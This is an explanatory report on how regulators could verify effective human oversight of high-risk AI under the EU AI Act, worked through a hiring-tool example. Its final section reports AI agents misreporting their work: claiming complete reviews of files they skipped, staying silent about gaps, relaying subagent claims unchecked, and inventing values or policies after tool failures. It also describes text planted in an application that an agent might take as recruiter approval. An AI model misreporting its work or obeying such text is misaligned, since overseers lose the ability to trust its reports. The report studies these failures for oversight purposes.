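# Automatically generated evidence of human oversight: how regulators could verify that AI systems are effectively overseen

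## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight and of logs

Human oversight of an AI system means assigning people to monitor the system while it is in use, and to intervene when needed, in order to reduce the risks it creates. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires this for "high-risk" AI systems, the category with the strictest requirements short of a ban. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, lists hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine among the areas this category covers. The EU published the Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps updated, the Act applies in part today and takes full effect in 2028.

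The Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. On its face, the text does not require these records to supply proof of human oversight for most systems.

### The hiring example and the basic terms

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to rank job applicants. The tool proposes rejecting those at the bottom, and a recruiter must review each rejection before the letter goes out. An inspector asks for proof that a person reviewed these rejections and had a real chance of changing them. The employer has a written policy, the recruiter's job description, and a file showing 300 clicks on "confirm" between 14:00 and 14:40 on one day. Eight seconds per applicant suggests a careless review, but the recruiter may have read the applications that morning in another program. A file showing two minutes per applicant would not prove a careful review either, because the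 recruiter may have left the window open and looked at a phone.

The Act divides responsibility between two organisations. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its authority. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces Article 3, which contains both definitions, with the recent changes marked. Here the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer; an employer that built the tool for its own use would be both. The recruiter is the reviewer, this report's term for the natural persons to whom the deployer assigns human oversight. The inspector works for a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks and enforces compliance once a system is on the market or in use.

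The tool may well be an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools such as email or databases. A hiring agent might fetch applications from a database, score them, draft the rejection letters and queue them for the recruiter. A program called the harness runs the agent and passes messages between the model and the tools, so the model does not fetch or send anything itself. The harness usually also writes the log, an automatic record of events as they happen. Whoever operates the harness therefore tends to hold the log, which affects who has to keep it.

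### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The 2026 amendments did not change Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page of its online AI Act Explorer, gives the wording as of 27 July 2026.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including with suitable human-machine interface tools, so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. Most of the difficulty in proving compliance arises because the Act does not define "effectively".

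Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems, so oversight is partly a backstop. The paragraph covers both use for the intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". In the hiring case, the obvious right at stake is non-discrimination, and a recruiter who only checks that each letter carries the correct name is not protecting it. Confirming rejections in bulk is arguably a foreseeable misuse that the provider should have planned for.

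Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A built-in measure might be a screen that keeps the "confirm" button inactive until the recruiter has opened the application. A measure for the deployer might be a cap on how many rejections one recruiter handles in an hour. The software can log the use of a built-in measure with little extra work, but compliance with the cap is recorded only if someone counts the rejections.

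Paragraph 4 contains the five abilities. The provider must supply the system in such a way that reviewers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- (a) Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. The recruiter would need to know, say, that the tool handles career breaks badly.
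- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The paragraph stresses systems that give recommendations for human decisions, which describes the hiring tool exactly. What it asks for is awareness. It does not ask that the reviewer be free of the bias.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. If the tool gives an applicant a 41, the recruiter has to know whether that is a percentile, a probability or something else.
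- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. For an agent that has already emailed half of a batch of rejections, it is not obvious what a safe state would be.

Paragraph 4 requires that a reviewer be *able* to do these five things, so a provider could satisfy it with an excellent tool that a particular recruiter then uses without reading anything. Software can record when a reviewer overrides a score or presses "stop" because these are events, but understanding a limitation is not an event it can record.

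Recital 73 is slightly more concrete, although recitals, the explanatory text before the articles of an EU law, are not binding by themselves. In the version on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page, human oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in operational constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator.

Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only provision in Article 14 that sets a number of reviewers and an act they must perform. The two-person rule does not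 apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border forces are obvious users of such systems, so this exception could exempt much of the use that the rule would otherwise cover.

### The duties that produce records

Article 12 is the logging provision. As the European Commission's *Article 12* sets it out, high-risk systems must "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. That is a duty about what the system can do. The logging capability must cover events relevant for three purposes:

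- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may undergo a substantial modification (roughly, an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose);
- helping the provider with post-market monitoring under Article 72;
- monitoring of the system's operation by the deployer under Article 26(5).

Nothing in this list concerns checking on the reviewer. Article 12(3) adds minimum content for remote biometric identification systems only. Their logs must be able to show the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result under Article 14(5). The log need only identify these people, so it may not show whether the two looked separately, for how long, or whether one of them had doubts. Article 12(3) also has no equivalent of the law enforcement exception, so the system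 must have a field for the names even where the law lets the police leave out the second person.

Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. Both duties apply only to logs "under their control". If the hiring tool runs on the software company's servers, the company probably controls the log and the employer may have nothing to keep. If a third firm runs the harness, perhaps neither of them controls the log, and the Act is unclear about that case. A careful employer would want a written contract, which could settle the matter.

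The remaining deployer duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The employer must use the tool according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A competent, trained recruiter may still lack the necessary authority if their manager expects every recommendation to go through. The employer must also monitor the tool's operation. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the relevant authority, and suspend use. It must tell workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and tell applicants that such a system is involved in decisions about them. These duties tend to produce documents such as training certificates, notices and incident reports, few of which concern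 any individual rejection.

Article 26(10) adds requirements for "post-remote" biometric identification, where the comparison happens later, for instance on stored footage. Deployers must document each use in the relevant police file, which the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority can request, except for sensitive operational data. Deployers must also submit annual reports on their use of such systems.

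The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data should allow the provider to evaluate whether the AI system still complies with the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. This is the closest the Act comes to a continuing check on oversight. A provider that sees recruiters at forty client companies reverse none of the system's recommendations for a year has reason to ask whether its interface still allows effective oversight. Deployers "may" provide this data, or the provider may gather it elsewhere, but Article 72 does not separately require deployers to hand over records of what their reviewers did.

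### A log of the system is not a log of the oversight

Together, the provisions require a system that people can oversee, a competent person assigned to oversee it, and a log of events. For most high-risk systems, no provision expressly requires a log of the oversight itself.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that current logs record inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, but that many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and the system, such as unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. It calls such logs "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work that humans and AI do together, by which it means that they already fall short of Article 12.

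This is convincing as a description of practice but contestable as a reading of the law. Article 12(3) requires the logs of biometric systems to identify the people who verify the results, which suggests that the legislators deliberately left such a requirement out for other systems. However, Article 12(2) covers events "relevant for" monitoring the system's operation, and a sudden rise in overrides is plainly relevant. Much may depend on whether the recruiter's "confirm" button is part of the AI tool. If it is, a click on it is an event in the system, and there is a decent argument that the tool must be able to log it. If the recruiter works in a separate applicant-tracking program, the argument is much weaker. The narrower reading, that only biometric systems must log human involvement, seems more natural, but a provider would be unwise to rely on it.

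The Act also does not require the log to be tamper-evident, meaning built so that later changes to its entries can be detected. Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not mention alteration. Article 15 requires cybersecurity against unauthorised third parties who attack the system, but it does not address an employer that edits its own records before an inspection. A plain text file that any administrator can rewrite appears to satisfy the wording of the logging provisions.

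Other parts of the Act narrow the gap. Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation showing that the system meets the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, but this covers the system's design before anyone uses it. The provider's instructions may be more promising, because the deployer has to follow them. If they tell the recruiter to record a reason for each confirmed rejection, an employer that keeps no reasons is in breach of Article 26, even though the Act itself never mentions reasons. The amount of evidence of oversight could therefore depend heavily on what providers put in their instructions, and they have commercial reasons to keep the burden on deployers light.

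Practitioners already advise deployers to document more than the Act requires. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control." It recommends having a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, what triggers an intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This advice is sensible, but an authority could not fine a deployer merely for ignoring it.

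### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, citing delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. Parliament took its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June. The act is dated 8 July, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July 2026.

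The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. For some of these products, a new Article 2(13) allows limits on specific requirements, including those on logging and oversight, where the product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.

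The postponement does not cover Article 72, which is in a different chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In practice it has little effect so far, because it requires providers to monitor their continued compliance with requirements that do not apply yet. The Commission must provide guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. The template will be voluntary, because the amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a binding one.

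The amended Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Each unit takes the date on which the first unit of the same type and model went on the market. So if the ranking tool goes on sale in October 2027 and its design stays the same, the provider can keep selling it, and employers can keep using it, without meeting Articles 12, 14 or 26. The exemption has no end date for private employers, but systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. AI products change often, so the exemption may not last long for most of them. An early dispute is likely to be over whether replacing the underlying model with a newer one counts as a significant change in design.

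### What a breach can cost

The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under Article 99(4) as amended (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). The better-known maximum of €35 million or 7% applies to the practices that Article 5 prohibits, not to failures of oversight or logging.

The list of finable provisions covers Articles 12 and 14 indirectly, through Article 16, which obliges providers to make sure that their systems meet the high-risk requirements. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* places log-keeping under Article 16(e). For deployers, the list of finable provisions refers directly to Article 26, so an employer with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, and now somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the lower of the two figures is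 the limit, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million risks at most €600,000.

Article 99 also sets a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. This should discourage firms from doctoring logs, provided that someone can detect it. Under the same article, authorities setting a fine must consider the technical and organisational measures the firm had in place, which gives deployers some reason to record their oversight even where no article requires it.

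### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

In EU product law, harmonised standards usually supply the detail for broad requirements like those of Article 14. The Commission asks the European standardisation organisations to write a technical standard. Once the standard is listed in the Official Journal, a system that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless shown otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that does so no longer has to argue from first principles what "effectively" means. If an authority disagrees, it has to show that the system falls short.

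The people who write the standards therefore settle much of what the law will mean in practice. If a standard on oversight required only a stop button and a training manual, a provider with both would have a strong claim to comply, whatever recruiters did with them. Outsiders can see only part of this work, and on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about it.

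The first listing, in October 2026, was EN 18286:2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that it deals with quality management for high-risk systems, meaning how a provider organises its own processes. A presumption about those processes does not settle whether a recruiter can effectively oversee a ranking tool. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and the European Union's amending regulation extended that task to Article 26. Where no listed standard or guideline covers effective oversight, a provider has to work out for itself what it is and what would show it.

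## What has to be shown before oversight counts as effective

Before anyone can collect evidence that oversight is effective, someone has to decide what the word means. The statement "the recruiter effectively oversees the ranking tool" can contain at least four claims, listed here roughly from the easiest to prove to the hardest:

1. **Capacity.** The recruiter could intervene, because they had the authority, the information and the time.
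2. **Review.** The recruiter did review this applicant's case.
3. **Correction.** The review corrects the tool when the tool is wrong.
4. **Harm.** Applicants suffer less unfair treatment because of the review.

| Claim | What could establish it in the hiring case | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Written authority to reverse rejections; a copy of what the screen displayed; caseload figures; a trial reversal that really stops the letter | Whether the recruiter ever used the capacity |
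| Review | A record for each applicant of the documents opened, the score displayed, the times and the recruiter's reasons | Whether the recruiter thought about what was on the screen |
| Correction | A test on applications with an agreed right answer, counting both the errors caught and the sound outputs wrongly reversed | Whether the recruiter does as well on an ordinary afternoon |
| Harm | A comparison of similar applicants with and without review, including a second assessment of a sample of rejections | Whether something other than the review made the difference |

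Proving one claim does not prove the next, and even a record of an intervention may not prove capacity. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a forum hosted by the European Commission, Phiri (2026) gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can show the override but may be unable to show what the clinician saw, which model version was running or whether intervention was still possible at that moment. In a reply, Royce Priem points out that some of these facts exist only at the time of the decision, so software must capture them then or they are lost. If the hiring agent had already sent the rejection letter, the log would accurately record a click on "reverse" that had no effect.

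*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty without supporting a finding that oversight was possible. A better-structured record can serve as evidence of compliance with Article 14, but keeping one does not fulfil the duty under that article.

### Four conditions on the reviewer

The most developed account of capacity comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions, which are jointly necessary and sufficient:

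- **Causal power.** The reviewer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. "Pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button, do not count. If a manager reinstates every rejection that the recruiter reverses, the recruiter has a pseudo-option.
- **Epistemic access.** The reviewer knows enough about the situation, including the risks, the available interventions and their likely effects. This knowledge need not be perfect.
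- **Self-control.** The reviewer can choose any available course of action and follow through. Lack of sleep can remove this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** The reviewer wants to reduce the risks, while giving other interests their due. A racist who oversees a university admissions system may meet the other three conditions and use them to do damage.

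On this account, meeting the first three conditions amounts to being morally responsible, and an effective reviewer must also have fitting intentions. A recruiter who gets eight seconds per applicant may therefore be ineffective without being to blame. Sterz and colleagues warn against applying this notion of responsibility directly in law.

They find that Article 14(4) reflects causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but has little equivalent for intentions, since the law is concerned with what people do. This gap is important in hiring, where the same person may have to invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness. These duties conflict when the only way to remedy unfairness is to invite someone who looks weaker on paper. Logs don't record intentions, but a bonus for filling vacancies quickly would be relevant evidence, and an inspector could ask for the recruiter's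 pay terms.

The conditions are weak as a standard of proof because they rely on the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different things. On their account, a reviewer knows enough if the knowledge lets them achieve their objectives. A training certificate cannot establish that. Someone has to watch whether the recruiter succeeds or fails, which provides evidence about correction as well as capacity.

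An overseer's capacity can also decline after they have demonstrated it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI systems wears down the attention and skills that oversight depends on, and that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's steps stop checking them closely. If they are right, evidence of capacity should be valid only for a limited time.

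Record-keeping can itself weaken oversight. Sterz and colleagues note that reviewers who must file a report after each override may refrain from overriding when they cannot easily explain their doubts. An employer that requires written reasons only for overrides therefore discourages them. Requiring reasons for a random sample of confirmations as well would reduce the imbalance.

### Judging oversight by the harm it prevents

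*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when needed to mitigate risk. Under this definition, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar, oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The paper distinguishes three forms of success, each more demanding than the one before.

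In **handover**, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The hiring tool might pass the recruiter a garbled application it cannot score, and the recruiter then needs to understand the situation well enough to carry on. In **error detection**, the person recognises an inadequate output that the system has presented as normal, and decides whether to override it. This is harder because nothing prompts the recruiter to look. In **synergy**, the person intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves sound ones unchanged, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone.

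A reviewer can detect many errors without achieving synergy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool proposes 300 rejections, of which 20 are wrong. The recruiter reverses 12 of the 20, a catch rate of 60%, but also reverses 30 rejections that were right. The review therefore raises the number of errors from 20 to 38, made up of 8 wrongful rejections and 30 needless interviews. The catch rate alone doesn't show whether the review reduced harm, because that also depends on how bad each kind of error is. The review reduced harm if a wrongful rejection is more than two and a half times as bad as a needless interview (12 × 2.5 = 30). A discrimination lawyer would probably say it is far worse than that, but the head of recruitment might not.

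Gaube and colleagues also work through a hiring case of their own, in which a tool transcribes recorded video interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which are more common when the applicant's first language is not English and can lower the score. The framework divides oversight into three layers. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, with a tool that warns of bad transcriptions. A technician watches scores across groups, and a compliance officer judges whether reported problems are fairness issues. The division makes sense because a hiring manager who sees one applicant at a time would struggle to notice that a whole group scores lower. Even a perfect record of the hiring manager's work would therefore be incomplete evidence of oversight. However, when the researchers documented the roles, they found a risk that splitting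 the work would diffuse responsibility between two designated overseers.

An outcome definition measures what people care about, but it is very hard to apply to hiring because the employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Harm may be rare because the tool is good, even if the reviewer does nothing, and one bad rejection does not prove that the oversight is poor. The definition may also miss some useful human work. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports law professor Melanie Fink's view that people are not great at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, but can give those affected the hearing they are entitled to. A recruiter who listens to a rejected applicant's objections provides a safeguard, even if that recruiter would do poorly on a test of error detection.

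### Checklists and empirical tests

A regulator has to turn these requirements into a procedure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes options ranging from checklists to empirical tests.

A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick: there is a stop button, the reviewer has had adequate training, and someone has told the reviewer about the tendency to overtrust AI. Auditors know the method from product safety, and small firms can afford it. But an employer could meet all three requirements while its recruiter confirms everything without reading it. It is also unclear how often to repeat the check and where the list should end, since one could keep adding items on the reviewer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

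In an empirical test, reviewers oversee the system for a set period while researchers measure whether they detect problematic outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. Researchers can also compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining a score, to see which supports oversight better. Such tests measure correction directly, but they require people trained to run them, and a result from one setting may not hold in another. A new test may be needed after each software update or change of staff, and a single study may not be enough for a reliable conclusion.

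Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists with tests, for instance by requiring a test where the checklist gives no clear result. This trigger seems to have one important flaw, since a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. Risk would be a better trigger, with tests for tools that reject thousands of people and checklists for the rest.

Neither method solves the problem of having no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so someone must choose one before testing whether recruiters catch unfair rejections. Langer, Lazar and Baum also warn that without concrete standards, a firm can justify almost any oversight arrangement after the fact as the best possible.

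A European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, could settle the choice, but it is still a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page about the draft from the German standards body DIN, gives a publication date of 7 August 2026 and a public enquiry period until 7 October. DIN says the draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may be less useful to an employer who wants to know how many rejections a recruiter can handle in an hour.

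### Proving that a reviewer "remains aware" of a bias

Article 14(4)(b), on awareness of automation bias, is the hardest requirement to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Awareness is an inner state. Inner states can be proved, as criminal courts regularly do with intent, but the available evidence of awareness is poor.

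The easiest evidence to produce is a notice or a training module, which proves that someone told the recruiter about the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect providers to interpret their duty as a duty to notify, and they reject that reading. They argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider that never assesses whether its measures made reviewers aware of the bias leaves the requirement meaningless.

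One proposal is that the occurrence of automation bias could itself count as evidence that the provider or deployer failed. But establishing this bias usually takes many decisions. A recruiter who confirmed one bad rejection may have over-relied on the tool, or may have weighed the application and judged it badly. Re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment after a complaint would probably cost too much. A standardised test might help one day, but psychologists still dispute how well the nearest precedent, the Implicit Association Test for unconscious bias, predicts behaviour.

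Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the only viable method for now. A psychologist would review the working conditions, such as what the recruiter knew about automation bias, and check the time stamps in the logs for signs of inattention. This is a sensible use of logs, but finding that the conditions encourage automation bias does not show that it affected a given applicant.

Calling a decision biased also requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a provider treats its hiring tool as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's own test. But selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, and a recruiter might reasonably not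 consider so small a difference unfair. EU non-discrimination law has relied more on context and judicial intuition than on such statistics. If the recruiter accepts the tool's list, it is therefore unclear whether they are showing automation bias or sound judgement.

Conduct is also weak evidence of awareness, because a recruiter who knows about automation bias may still give in to it at the end of a long day, while one who has never heard of it may check every file. Evidence of conduct is more useful to applicants than evidence of awareness, but it does not establish awareness. The provision also binds the provider, while the employer controls workload and working conditions, which contribute to the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read a matching duty for deployers into Article 26(2). They add that a provider worried about liability might design its tool to encourage reversals,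 leaving the employer and the applicants to bear the consequences of overcorrection.

### Whether Article 14 requires a capacity, a practice or a result

Article 14 lists abilities, so its wording favours the reading that a human must have the capacity to oversee the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) adopts this reading, stating that the article does not require a human to be present, only "that a human be able to override."

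*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a more demanding version. It distinguishes a gate, a person whose input the process needs to produce a decision, from a switch, a person who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. Overseers are switches who are systematically prepared and placed to reduce risk substantially. The recruiter who must click "confirm" on every rejection is a gate, and clicking without judgement does not make anyone an overseer. One person can hold both roles, but running a process makes it harder to keep a critical distance from it, so Baum and Laux recommend an independent overseer at another level. The paper sets out a general taxonomy and does not aim to interpret the Act's own terms, which limits its weight in a legal dispute.

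The argument that someone must actually carry out oversight, and not just be able to, rests mainly on the employer's duties under Article 26. It would be odd if an employer could comply by appointing a capable recruiter who never opened a file. An argument against this reading is that the legislators required a specific act of review only for biometric identification.

A duty to achieve a result has the least support in the text, because oversight must only "aim" to prevent or minimise risks. However, Sterz and colleagues read the word "effectively" as requiring measures that are at least capable of achieving that aim. This seems the best reading, and it makes results relevant as evidence of that capability. One missed case of discrimination would not put the provider in breach, but if trained recruiters at many client firms missed most such cases, the provider would have a hard time arguing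 that people can effectively oversee its tool.

The European Commission cannot settle the question with guidelines. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises the drafts, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so an employer cannot avoid the requirements altogether by pointing to its recruiter's involvement.

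Data protection law may require more than the capacity to intervene. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In its *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores, the Court looked at whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even where a person had the formal power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still count as automated under Article 22. An employer could therefore prove that its recruiter was able to reverse the tool's rejections and still lose a data protection case because the recruiter simply followed the tool.

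## Why an AI system's own report is weak evidence

The easiest evidence for an employer to give an inspector is a statement from the hiring agent itself. At the end of each batch, the agent could write that it read all 300 applications, scored them against the published criteria, and sent the letters after the recruiter approved them. This is a self-report, meaning an AI system's own statement of what it did, why, or who approved it. It contains what the inspector hopes to find.

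### Three kinds of self-report

The **final message** is the summary an agent writes when it finishes a task. The **visible reasoning**, also called the chain of thought, is text that many models write while working out an answer. It might show why one applicant scored lower than another. The **approval note** is a line in which the agent itself records that a person approved something, such as "rejections 1–300 approved by the recruiter". All three can be false without any intent to deceive.

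A model writes its final message from the text in its context, which after a long task may include hundreds of tool results. Nothing ensures that the summary matches them. Such summaries usually end with a sentence like "All applications reviewed", which a model may write even if it never opened the last forty files. Agents can also pass on errors from subagents, the helper agents that do parts of a job for them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic has acknowledged that its Claude Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without checking them.

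Visible reasoning can leave out whatever determined the answer, because a model can do part of the work internally without writing it down.

An approval note depends on how the agent interpreted what a person did. The recruiter may have written "looks fine" about the first twenty letters, and the agent may have applied that to all 300. An application could contain the sentence "HR has already cleared this candidate", which the agent might mistake for a message from the recruiter. Even an accurate note shows only that someone agreed, and people can agree without reading the letters.

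Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, define a false completion report without mentioning intent. A report is unfaithful if it claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task as required, but the record of the agent's steps does not support that conclusion. This definition suits inspectors because they need only the record and the report to apply it. They can avoid the argument about inner states that makes awareness of automation bias so hard to prove.

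### OverclaimBench: claims of a complete review

The most direct test of final messages is OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues built to measure how often agents report work they did not do. It has five file-review tasks:

- turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief;
- vetting a collection of mathematical proofs before sign-off;
- auditing the code of a billing service for security problems;
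- reviewing the configuration of a computing infrastructure;
- deciding whether a payments service is ready for release.

All five were feasible. The researchers did not break any tools, and the files fit within the amount of text each model can process at once, so a lack of room could not explain why an agent skipped a file. The prompts were neutral and asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

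The researchers tested twelve models. Eight were proprietary, including Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each ran in its maker's command-line program. The other four had openly available weights and ran in Anthropic's program, Claude Code. The researchers ran each model 20 times on each task, except for the three code tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

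To measure coverage, the researchers listed the lines in each file that appear nowhere else in the material. A file counted as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of a tool call, but not if only its filename appeared in a directory listing. This measure relies on the transcript, not on any model's judgement. It is generous, because an agent that saw one line of a long file got credit for the whole file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each agent's final message and saved report with the list of touched files.

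The researchers also planted between one and four defects in each task and recorded which lines an agent had to read to find them.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Agent skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Agent skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Agent skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

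Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the agent misled by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the gap. The share of incomplete runs that were misleading ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but it did not mention the gap in another 54. A check for false statements alone would have ranked it the most honest of the twelve models.

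An inspector needs to know how likely a review is to be complete when the report mentions no gap. The agent admitted a gap in 152 runs. Of the other 988, it had touched every file in only 366, or 37%. On these tasks, a report with no admitted gap was therefore more likely to come from an incomplete review than from a complete one.

Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed everything missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. This is because agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of those runs came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But anyone reading their reports would have known to look again.

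Better coverage did not make the reports more likely to disclose gaps. In 1,200 further runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Requiring them raised the share of complete reviews, but between 83% and 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap. Within a model family, the more capable models were no more likely to disclose partial work than the weaker ones.

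The 67.9% is not an estimate of how often agents skip files in ordinary work. The researchers deliberately made the tasks demanding, because simpler collections of files did not reliably lead agents to skip any, and developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The 80.4% probably applies better to ordinary work, since it describes what agents write once they have skipped something, but it varied widely across only five tasks.

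### Tools that fail without signalling it

An agent can also misreport because the software around it failed. For *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems in 16 domains, including human resources. Each question required an exact value that the model could get only from a tool, and the researchers made the tool fail in one of eight ways. They mainly tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now old, and based their main results on the 688 questions that the tool was meant to answer.

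A response counted as dishonest if the model stated a value that the tool's output could not support, or declined to answer for an invented reason, such as a nonexistent policy. With a neutral prompt, 10.17% of responses were dishonest. The rate was 14.10% with a prompt typical of real deployments, which tells the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. It was 24.67% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, although that figure comes from a somewhat different procedure.

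The kind of failure affected the model's honesty far more than the prompt did. In two of the eight types, a server error and a time-out, the tool returned the status "error", and the model never misreported these with the deployment prompt. In the other six, the tool returned the status "ok" with unusable content, such as an empty field or a corrupted value. The model had to detect these failures itself and often misreported them. Dishonesty was most common when a value was replaced by the word "redacted", at 45.3% of responses.

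This is a problem for hiring, where redacting fields is a normal precaution. An employer that hides dates of birth from its ranking tool to prevent age discrimination creates the kind of field that the model handled worst.

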